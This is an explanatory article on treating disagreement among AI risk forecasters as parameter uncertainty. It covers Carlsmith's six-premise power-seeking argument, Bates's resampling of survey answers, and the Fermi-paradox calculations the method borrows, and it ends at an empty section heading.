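# Treating disagreement among AI risk forecasters as parameter uncertainty

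## The chain of premises, the forecasters' answers and the terms needed

Treating disagreement among AI risk forecasters as parameter uncertainty turns many people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe into a distribution of possible risks. It applies to estimates in which a forecaster divides the path to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Forecasters who use the same steps can reach results several orders of magnitude apart. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and also writes as Froolow, proposed treating that spread as uncertainty about the inputs and working out what it implies for the overall risk. He took the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations.

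### Carlsmith's six premises

The list of steps comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and first made public in April 2021. He worries about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they model the world well enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. His argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070.

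| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
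| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% | 5.1% |

An ordered list like this is a chain, and a premise estimate is one person's probability for one of its steps. A person's individual product is all six of their premise estimates multiplied together. Carlsmith's is about 5%.

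Every figure in the middle column is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that something else is true. The 80% for incentives is the chance of strong incentives in those futures where APS systems have already become possible and affordable, and it says nothing about the other futures. The rule for joining two such numbers is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

so premises 1 and 2 hold together with probability 65% × 80% = 52%. The same rule carries on down the chain for as many steps as it has. It only works if the forecaster has really imagined the earlier steps coming true before answering the next one, and Carlsmith warned that people may find this hard to do, in which case they will treat the premises as less connected than they are.

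A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. A forecaster who doubts one premise strongly enough will therefore reach a low overall probability, whatever they think of the other five. A high overall probability requires high answers for all six premises.

Carlsmith's lowest answers are 40%, for premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought it plausible that training hard against any visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he was unsure how often a dangerous system would still look attractive to deploy. On premise 5, he pointed to the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he put at about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the complete disempowerment of humanity.

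He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and his own checks support that caution. Low-end figures for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and high-end figures gave about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Sampling from ranges for the premises narrowed the spread a bit, though he noted that this failed to capture some of the correlations between them. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. Bates could find no published account of which premise estimates had changed.

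Open Philanthropy asked a dozen outside reviewers to comment on a draft, and most of them gave their own probabilities for the same premises. Their overall figures ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77% from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. On premise 5 alone, the answers ranged from under 1% to 95%. The disagreement has not obviously narrowed since then. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still argues that the case depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis (roughly, that agents with very different goals will tend to find power useful for reaching them). He also argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a strong enough form.

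### Odds and two kinds of average

With answers this far apart, the choice of average makes a large difference. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. The other average in this debate is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, and 1% is 1 to 99. The geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. The mean odds are then converted back to a probability.

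If one forecaster answers 99% and another answers 1%, the arithmetic mean is 50%. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 99 × 1/99, which is 1, or a probability of 50%. The two averages agree because the answers are equally far from 50%.

If three forecasters give probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 20.3%. The corresponding odds are 1, 1/9 and 1/99. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/891, or about 1/9.6, which is a probability of about 9.4%, less than half the arithmetic mean.

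| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10%, 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 50%, 10%, 1% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 50%, 10%, 0.01% | 20.0% | 2.2% |

In the last row, the most sceptical forecaster's answer is a hundred times lower. The arithmetic mean barely changes, since almost all of it comes from the forecaster at 50%, while the geometric mean of odds drops by more than three quarters. An answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers were. There is still disagreement about which behaviour is right. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which works through the 10% and 1% case, calls 3.2% a bad answer and prefers the arithmetic mean. Bates takes his headline figure from the geometric mean of odds.

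### Two kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form the modeller takes as given, such as whether to assign premise 3 a probability of 15%, 40% or 75%. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form itself, that is, which steps the model has and how they combine.

Carlsmith points out that the catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without a strong incentive to do so, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. The product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he said he would probably add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He also recast the argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 5% as well,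 but he had the first answer in mind when he chose them, and he didn't claim that the exercise did much to correct bias.

Bates deals almost entirely with parameter uncertainty. He accepts a version of Carlsmith's chain and asks what follows if nobody knows the right numbers for it. He acknowledges that his more radical results "only hold under quite specific structural assumptions".

Disagreement is the spread of answers between people. It differs from both kinds of uncertainty, although the method uses it to represent one of them. Two forecasters who answer 5% and 95% disagree widely, yet each may feel quite sure. A lone forecaster who cannot choose between 5% and 95% is deeply uncertain, but there is no disagreement because there is only one person.

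### How the essay came about

The 3% figure recurs because it was a threshold for the prize Bates was writing for. The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, expected to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars based on its views on AI. In September 2022 it offered money to anyone who could change those views. Nick Beckstead, who set out the terms, estimated a 15% chance that, if someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its future potential through loss of control of AGI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here roughly AI that could cheaply do any job a human can.) An analysis that moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

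Beckstead was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and said that he would probably update if someone persuaded him that the premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities. His 15% is conditional on AGI arriving, so it isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by the 65% he gave premise 1 yields about 8%, which closes some of the gap. Beckstead said he meant his figures as fair betting odds, at which he would be about equally willing to take either side of a bet. A bet needs a single number, but Bates thought the distribution around that number mattered at least as much.

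The fund collapsed before it could judge the entries. Its team resigned on 10 November 2022 as FTX ran out of money. In a letter reported by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead, by then writing only for himself, told contestants that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

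Open Philanthropy (2022) then promised a contest of its own so that work already done would not be wasted. The prizes were much smaller, totaling $225,000 across six winners. The question about catastrophe was nearly the same, and the judges' answers to it ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The contest suited an essay about the shape of a probability distribution, because its rules said that an essay could succeed by changing the shape of a judge's distribution even if the central estimate stayed the same (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

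Bates won one of the two third prizes, worth $25,000, from 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, and that they had liked some entries for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected.

### The claim

Resampling across forecasters means drawing each premise estimate from a randomly chosen forecaster, multiplying the draws, and repeating this thousands of times. About half of the resulting products fall below 3%, from which Bates concludes that the world's risk of AI catastrophe is more likely than not under 3%.

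Before accepting this, a person has to answer several questions:

- What is the result for? A funder setting betting odds needs some average of the distribution, and the two averages can differ severalfold. The share of low-risk products is another quantity again.
- Can disagreement between forecasters stand in for uncertainty about the premises? Some of the spread may come from people reading the same premise differently.
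- Do one forecaster's answers hang together? Someone who expects premise 3 to hold may, for the same reasons, expect premise 5 to hold, and drawing the two answers from different people breaks that link.
- Does every forecaster deserve the same weight? Under equal weights, an answer of 0.1% from one reviewer turns up as often as an answer of 75% from another, and it does far more to the product.
- Is the chain right? If catastrophe can arrive by routes that skip a premise, a low product may only mean that one route is unlikely.

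## How the Fermi paradox calculation works

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, and humans should have seen some sign of them by now. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), whose method Bates borrowed, attributes the paradox to multiplying single best guesses for a string of unknowns as if each were certain. If the calculation carries the uncertainty about each unknown through to the end, an empty galaxy is no longer surprising.

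### The Drake equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way at any one time. The right-hand column below shows how uncertain Sandberg and colleagues were about each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
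| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | almost 0 to almost 1 |
| fi | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

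Multiplying the factors before L gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. If one appears every century and each lasts 10,000 years, about 100 exist at once.

Like Carlsmith's premises, each fraction assumes the step before it, but Drake's calculation produces a count that can run into the millions rather than a probability. Astronomers know the first two factors fairly well and have very little evidence for the last four. Published values of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues thought that even this range, which spans eleven powers of ten, understated the uncertainty.

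### The toy case

They make their point with invented numbers. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a given star. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Someone working with point estimates would reason like this:

1. The best guess for each factor is the middle of its range, 0.1.
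2. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion per star.
3. Across 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100.
4. The chance that every star fails to produce one is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10¹¹, which is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

An empty galaxy would then be as good as impossible, and seeing one would be a real paradox.

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the first step. The computer draws a random value for each of the nine factors from its range, multiplies the values to get a per-star chance, and calculates the probability that a galaxy with that chance is empty. It repeats this many times, and the answers average 21.45%.

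The expected number of civilisations is still 100. The mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, so spreading each factor around 0.1 changes the distribution of N but not its mean. The median is about 9, fewer than one draw in five exceeds 100, and roughly a quarter fall below 1. A few very large draws pull the mean up. The largest possible N, when all nine factors equal 0.2, is 51,200.

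| | Point estimates | Uncertainty carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 100 | about 9 |
| Chance of an empty galaxy | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 21.45% |

In the toy case, each draw of the nine unknown numbers applies to the whole galaxy, so if one of them is very low, it is low for every star. If the factors instead varied independently from star to star, high and low values would average out over 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would fall back to almost zero.

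Scott Alexander simplified this to a coin flip in *SSC Journal Club* (2018), on Slate Star Codex Abridged. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none, because the coin may have landed tails.

### The chance of an empty galaxy

For a known N, the chance that the galaxy is empty is very close to e⁻ᴺ. When N is uncertain, the chance is the average of that quantity over everything N might be:

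P(empty) = ∫ e⁻ᴺ p(N) dN,

where p(N) is the probability density of N. The function e⁻ᴺ is close to zero for any large N and close to one for any small N. It equals 0.7% at N = 5, 37% at N = 1, 90% at N = 0.1 and 99.9% at N = 0.001.

This is why a long low tail has so much influence. Moving a quarter of the probability from N = 100 to N = 0.001 raises the chance of an empty galaxy from almost zero to about 25%. Moving it to N = 1 million instead leaves the chance at almost zero, though the mean rises sharply. Draws above about 5 add almost nothing to the average chance, while draws below 0.1 count almost in full, so the integral is close to the share of the distribution below N = 1. Sandberg and colleagues found a difference of only 1% in one of their cases, and from then on they reported the share below 1 instead.

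Multiplying a forecaster's estimates for AI risk gives a probability of catastrophe directly, without applying e⁻ᴺ. So the low-risk share can't be read as a chance of safety, unlike the share below N = 1, which can be read as a chance of being alone.

### Resampling the published estimates

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues needed a distribution for each factor, and they got one in two quite different ways.

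One method was to resample across the dozens of published estimates, as Bates later did across AI forecasters, so that each synthetic N combines figures from different astronomers. The 2018 paper's brief justification is that individual estimates include no information about their own uncertainty, so the variation between them can serve as a proxy.

In 64% of the published estimates, taken whole, N is above 100. The synthetic estimates also look optimistic, with a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. But their low tail spans more than 30 powers of ten, because a few authors gave extremely small values for one factor or another. N is below 1 in 30% of the synthetic estimates. In 10% of them it is below 10⁻¹⁰, and humanity would then probably be alone in the observable universe.

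Sandberg and colleagues computed a bootstrap interval to check whether a few outliers were producing these results. A bootstrap draws a new list from the existing estimates, with repeats allowed, and reruns the calculation. Repeating this many times shows how much the answer depends on which estimates happened to be included. The interval was 27% to 52% for the share below 1, and 0.2% to 20% for the share below 10⁻¹⁰. The claim about the galaxy is therefore fairly stable under this test, while the claim about the observable universe depends on a handful of estimates.

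### The authors' own distributions

For the other method, Sandberg and colleagues mostly set aside the published guesses and assessed how much scientists know about each factor. For six of the seven factors, they used a log-uniform distribution over the range in the table, which makes every power of ten within the range equally likely.

They treated the origin of life differently. If life begins at a rate of λ events per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable chemistry, over a time t, then the fraction of habitable planets where it begins is

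fl = 1 − e^(−λVt).

The time available could vary by a factor of a thousand, depending on whether life can start at any point or only during some rare geological upheaval. The volume could vary by twenty powers of ten, since the chemistry might work throughout an ocean or only in thin films on hot rock. The rate is the most uncertain of the three. If the first living system had to come together by blind search, the waiting time would grow exponentially with the size of the molecules, and nobody knows how large they had to be. Sandberg and colleagues put the combined uncertainty at 200 powers of ten or more. They modelled the product of the three, λVt, as log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They centred it on one event per planet, a high value chosen to make their own case harder.

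With these inputs, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. N has a 52% chance of being below 1 and a 38% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰.

This result doesn't depend on disagreement. The share below 1 comes from three people's judgement of what chemistry and biology leave uncertain, so it could still have been 52% if every astronomer in the literature had given the same seven numbers. It is also the stronger of the two results, and Bates's essay has no counterpart to it. An equivalent for AI would start from the evidence on each of Carlsmith's premises and estimate the range of probabilities that evidence allows.

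The calculation so far leaves out the fact that nobody has detected aliens. Including it raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure uses only a search of a thousand nearby stars, and the high one assumes that a long-lived civilisation would have settled the galaxy by now. The update mainly changes the estimate of whichever factor was most uncertain beforehand. The median for fl drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for L drops by a factor of at most 2. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the lack of detections provides very little evidence about whether humanity will soon destroy itself.

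### Criticism of the method

A fraction can't be larger than 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening the uncertainty about it mostly adds low values. When a calculation multiplies several such fractions, this raises the resulting probability of an empty galaxy. The 2018 paper counts the possibility of alternative genetic systems as a further source of uncertainty about life. One critic noted that an extra route to life should make life more likely, but if it only widens the range for fl, it makes an empty galaxy more likely.

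Defenders reply that this lopsidedness is their whole argument, because a paradox arises only if someone can show that none of the factors is tiny, and nobody can. Kipping and Lewis (2024) take the same view in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* They reduce the equation to one ratio, the rate at which technological civilisations appear over the rate at which they vanish. They see no sensible lower limit on this ratio, and regard 10⁻³⁰ as no less compatible with astronomical observations than 10⁻¹⁰. This is a good reply for the Fermi question, but the analyst still has to justify the length of the tail from evidence, factor by factor. The same is true of Carlsmith's six premises, which have the same upper limit and also lack a lower one.

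Most of the 52% comes from the long lower tail of one factor, the rate at which life originates. Sandberg and colleagues showed that with every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about the origin of life alone still puts 41% of the distribution below N = 1. This share is large because the uncertainty is so wide. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, centred on one event per planet, has 42% of its area below one event per ten billion planets. Moving the centre up by ten powers of ten only lowers that to 34%.

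The software company Lumina rebuilt the model but could not reproduce the 52% exactly, even after looking at the original code. It got 48% using the bell curve for λVt, and 84% using separate ranges for time, volume and rate, which the paper also describes. Lumina considers the range for the origin of life implausibly wide, since the middle half of it runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴ events per planet. A factor that uncertain behaves almost like Alexander's coin, with life beginning nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. Lumina therefore tried less uncertain values for fl. The share below 1 was 17% with fl fixed at 16%, 23% with a moderate spread of values averaging about 9%, and 10% with life beginning on every habitable planet. Under these assumptions, an empty galaxy is still unsurprising but no longer more likely than not.

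A critic tried to trace the lowest estimates taken from the literature for the origin of life and of intelligence back to their sources, was able to check six, and found four misreported. Some of the numbers did not appear in the cited source, and others measured something else. One was inferred from the absence of alien probes, so it was already based on the observation the calculation was supposed to explain. The critic didn't check the high estimates, which may be misreported as often.

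Bootstrapping does not protect against this error, because it resamples the entries on the list without checking whether they were copied correctly. Sandberg and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that sceptics about alien life seldom publish a number, so the literature probably leans optimistic to begin with. They can also rely on their own distributions, which barely use those entries, but Bates has no such alternative. The practical lesson for anyone resampling AI forecasts is to read the lowest answers first.

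Both calculations also treat the factors as uncorrelated. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading from planet to planet and gamma-ray bursts sterilising whole regions at once, and found that each had a modest effect. The toy case suggests why. If all nine factors are really one unknown number, so that when one is low they are all low, the chance of an empty galaxy rises only from 21% to about 28%, but the mean number of civilisations rises from 100 to 5,120. Ignoring correlation could therefore be a bigger problem in AI risk, where people often want the mean.

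### Later work, up to 2026

Much of the later argument concerns the origin of life. Fossils suggest that life on Earth began early, but Sandberg and colleagues treated this as only weak evidence that life begins easily. If intelligence takes about four billion years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers, so we would see an early start even if life rarely begins. The critic who traced the low estimates gave the early start more weight. Relying on a 2002 analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, he put fl between 1% and 100%. He also used more optimistic values for some of the other factors, and calculated only a 6% chance that there are no other civilizations in the galaxy.

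Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think that Lineweaver and Davis's high figure came largely from their starting assumptions. A flat prior on a probability between 0 and 1 gives all the values below 0.1% a combined chance of only one in a thousand, even though it sounds neutral. Brewer and colleagues prefer a prior that spreads the rate evenly over many powers of ten. In the simplest model they discuss, an early start fits best with a rate of about two events per billion years. As the rate falls towards zero, the fit levels off at roughly 30% of that peak, so the evidence slightly favours higher rates but doesn't rule out very low ones.

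Others find the evidence stronger. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for the selection effect and still gets odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions. The calculation uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) challenges the selection effect more directly. It argues that we should judge the probabilities as they stood before life appeared, when Earth was a typical lifeless planet. With equal priors, this approach gives a probability above 0.91 that life starts quickly.

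Taken at face value, odds of 13 to 1 would greatly lower the 52%. Sandberg and colleagues in effect gave equal probability to life starting fast and life starting slowly, and those odds would reduce the probability of a slow start to about 7%. But Kipping adds that the date may not hold up and that Earth-like conditions may be rare. If they are rare, a low value of ne, the number of habitable planets, would restore the low tail. Sandberg and colleagues let that factor vary only tenfold, although they knew of arguments that put it below 10⁻¹².

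Two other groups have reached similar conclusions with different models. Kipping and Lewis suppose that the galaxy has a fixed number of places where a civilisation could arise. If *x* is the ratio of civilisations' appearances to disappearances, the fraction of places occupied is F = *x*/(1 + *x*). Spreading *x* evenly over powers of ten gives F a probability density proportional to 1/[F(1 − F)], which is highest near 0 and 1. The galaxy is therefore probably either nearly empty or nearly full, and it doesn't look full. This version has only one unknown, which avoids the objection that the result comes from multiplying a long list of fractions, but it depends heavily on the even spread over powers of ten.

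Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, ask instead how likely Earth was to have picked up a signal in the 65 years it has been able to listen. In their model, planets move between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age", and can fall back. They drew eight parameters at random 100,000 times and assumed that signals carry no further than 500 light years. If 10% of stars have a habitable planet, the median probability of contact is below 7%, and if 60% do, it is below 42%. They call their parameter ranges "certainly arbitrary". The probabilities also cluster near 0% and 100%, as in Kipping and Lewis's model, so the median is a poor guide to the overall chance of contact, which is the mean across all the draws. With so many draws near 100%, that mean must be well above 7%.

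## Building a distribution of AI risk from forecasters' answers

Resampling needs several people's answers to the same chain of premises, and in 2022 these were hard to find. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, which host much of the debate about AI risk, for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. He found eleven, one from Carlsmith and ten from Carlsmith's reviewers. Carlsmith's question differed from the Future Fund's in ways that mattered for the contest, so Bates ran his own survey and kept the eleven sets of answers as a check.

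Anyone repeating the exercise can follow the same order: define the event and its conditions, word each question so that it assumes the earlier steps have happened, collect each person's answers, clean and resample them, and report the whole distribution.

### Fixing the event and wording the questions

To match the Future Fund's question, Bates dropped Carlsmith's first premise, removed the deadline on the catastrophe, and added a question to exclude disasters that people order an AI to cause. In the table, "aligned" systems are roughly those that do what people want, and the averages are geometric means of odds.

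| Question, assuming everything above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% |
| 2. Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% |
| 4. AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
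| 5. Its power grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

A low product in this survey means a low risk of losing control of AGI, but not necessarily a safe future, because of the question about deliberate misuse. Someone who answers 10% to that question thinks misuse is 90% likely, so their product will be low even though they expect a disaster. The averages multiply to 18.7% with the question and about 30% without it.

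Bates says he has no particular expertise in survey design, and he lists several faults in his survey. He thinks the most serious is that he never told respondents whether to assume that no other existential catastrophe would happen first. Some assumed this and others didn't, so he thinks the answers are slightly too high on average. Respondents also had different ideas of what "alignment" meant.

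He also failed to make respondents assume that AGI arrives by 2070, as the Future Fund's question did. Seven expected it after 2070, and three more named 2070 exactly. Bates found no significant difference between the early and late groups and kept all the responses, but the late group was so small that only a large difference would have shown up.

### Collecting and cleaning the answers

Forty-two people took the survey, recruited from the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and the readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as full or marginal experts. The respondents were already interested in AI risk and chose to take part, so the result describes what that group believes. Bates makes the same point about his headline figure.

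The answers should stay in a table with one row per person. Resampling needs only a list of answers for each question, but the rows are needed later to compare the synthetic estimates with the product of each person's own answers, test whether answers to different questions are correlated, or give some people more weight than others.

Asking each person for the overall probability directly also helps. Bates did this and got an average of 23.2%, not far above the product of the averages, and he took this as a sign that the answers were consistent. That is some reassurance about the group, but the two averages can agree even if many individuals contradict themselves.

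He asked for a single number per question. Some respondents told him that their beliefs had two peaks, which a single number can't express. A person torn between 5% and 95% might well write 50%, and would then count as a moderate in the resampling. This makes the answers look closer together than they should, while the ambiguity over "alignment" probably pushes them further apart. The data can't show which effect is larger.

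Most of the data cleaning involved fixing formatting. About a third of respondents typed "50%" where the form required "50", and a validation question at the end caught these errors. One person gave a date in the past for the invention of AGI and explained that they meant it. Deleting odd-looking answers without reading the comments would remove sincere ones like this.

Bates's only substantive change was to replace every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%, because the geometric mean of odds does not work at either extreme. He argues, reasonably, that people who write 0% or 100% mean "almost certain", but the replacement reverses the order of some answers. For example, an answer of 0% now counts as 1%, which is ten times higher than an answer of 0.1%.

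Part of this problem doesn't affect the low-risk share at 3%. A product that contains a factor of 1% can't be larger than 1%, so it falls below 3% whether the analyst records the answer as 0%, 0.1% or 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates puts at 1.6%, does depend on which value is used. Anyone reporting it should rerun the analysis with a few replacements for 0% and see how much it changes.

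### The resampling algorithm

The inputs are a risk threshold t, a number of runs S, and the table of answers, where p[i, j] is forecaster i's probability for premise j.

```
Repeat S times:
    Set R to 1
    For each premise j in the chain:
        Pick a forecaster i at random from those who answered j
        Multiply R by p[i, j]
    Store R as one synthetic estimate

Low-risk share = (number of stored estimates below t) / S
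```

The program picks a forecaster separately for each premise. If the analyst moves this step outside the inner loop, one forecaster supplies the whole chain, and the program returns the product of each forecaster's own answers instead. Running both versions takes almost no extra work, and the difference between them shows how much of the result comes from mixing people's answers.

Bates used 5,000 runs. With S runs, the standard error of a share q is the square root of q(1 − q)/S, so a share near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. More runs would shrink this error, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 42 respondents. A bootstrap over the respondents, like the one Sandberg and colleagues ran on the Drake estimates, would estimate that uncertainty, but Bates didn't report one.

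### A worked example

Suppose that a chain has three premises and three forecasters answer it.

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Individual product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 90% | 64.8% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.3% |

Each premise can take its answer from any of the three forecasters, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely synthetic estimates, few enough to list in full. With 42 people and six questions there would be about 5.5 billion, so Bates sampled from them. Estimates below 3% are in bold.

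| Answers drawn for premises 1 and 2 | Premise 3 from A (90%) | Premise 3 from B (50%) | Premise 3 from C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, A 80% | 64.8% | 36% | 14.4% |
| A 90%, B 50% | 40.5% | 22.5% | 9% |
| A 90%, C 5% | 4.05% | **2.25%** | **0.9%** |
| B 60%, A 80% | 43.2% | 24% | 9.6% |
| B 60%, B 50% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| B 60%, C 5% | **2.7%** | **1.5%** | **0.6%** |
| C 30%, A 80% | 21.6% | 12% | 4.8% |
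| C 30%, B 50% | 13.5% | 7.5% | 3% |
| C 30%, C 5% | **1.35%** | **0.75%** | **0.3%** |

Only three of the 27 estimates are views that a forecaster actually holds. The mean of all 27 is 14.4%, the median is 9%, and eight of them, or about 30%, are below 3%.

All eight low-risk estimates use C's answer of 5% to premise 2. Only one other estimate uses that answer, and it reaches 4.05% because A's answer to both of the other premises is 90%. If C had answered 40% to premise 2, only one of the 27 estimates would be low-risk, instead of eight. Changing A's answers has far less effect. If A had answered 100% to all three premises, seven of the eight estimates would still be below 3%, and the eighth would be exactly 3%.

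A bootstrap shows this dependence on C. Drawing three forecasters with replacement leaves C out 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time. In those samples the low-risk share is zero, because the lowest estimate that combining A's and B's answers can produce is 15%. Three forecasters is a very small sample, but a larger survey has the same weakness if its very low answers come from a handful of people.

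### What Bates found

About 38% of the synthetic estimates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* fell into the lowest band on Bates's chart, and about another 13% lay between that band and 3%. Together these make up about 51% of the estimates, so the median is just under 3%. Around 5% of the estimates were 50% or higher.

These figures come from the fourth version of the document, which Bates entered in the contest. The online essay has the same wording, but a commenter there gave the share below 1% as 33.2%. If that is correct and the 13% still holds, the total below 3% is about 46%.

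The difference is small, but it matters for Bates's main claim that the risk is "more probable than not" below 3%, which requires the share to be above 50%. Even 51% is less than two standard errors above half on simulation noise alone, and the choice of respondents adds more uncertainty. The survey therefore supports only "about half". For most purposes this changes little, since a 46% chance of a low-risk world would be nearly as interesting as a 51% chance.

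### Why the low answers win

High and low draws nearly cancel out when the differences are small. Three answers of 60% multiply to 21.6%, while 50%, 60% and 70% multiply to 21%. Bates points out that the cancelling stops once the answers are far apart, contrary to what people tend to expect. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%, but changing one of them to 10% and another to 100% lowers the product to 1.3%. Because 10% is a sixth of 60%, offsetting it would take another answer six times as large as 60%, or 360%.

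A low answer to one question can reduce the product by a larger factor than a high answer can increase it. If the other five answers stay at their survey averages, raising the answer on whether AI's power grows until humanity loses control from its average of 57% to 100% increases the product from 18.7% to about 33%. Lowering that answer to 9% reduces the product to just below 3%.

Answers that low were rare in the survey. Replying to a commenter, Bates counted five people who gave one answer below 10%, two who gave two, two who gave three, and one who gave four. That makes 19 answers out of roughly 250, or about one in 13. But a synthetic estimate draws six answers, and the chance that at least one of them is below 10% is no less than

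1 − (1 − 19/252)⁶ ≈ 37%.

The share of synthetic estimates that include a low answer would be even higher if the low answers were concentrated on a few questions. So a small minority of answers can appear in more than a third of the synthetic estimates.

Bates calls his conclusion "mathematically inevitable" if catastrophe requires every step in a series to go wrong. Wide disagreement among forecasters makes the skew close to inevitable, but the size of the low-risk share depends on how many low answers they give and how low those answers are. If everyone answered between 80% and 95% to all six questions, every synthetic estimate would lie between 26% and 74%, far above 3%.

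### Runs on Carlsmith's figures

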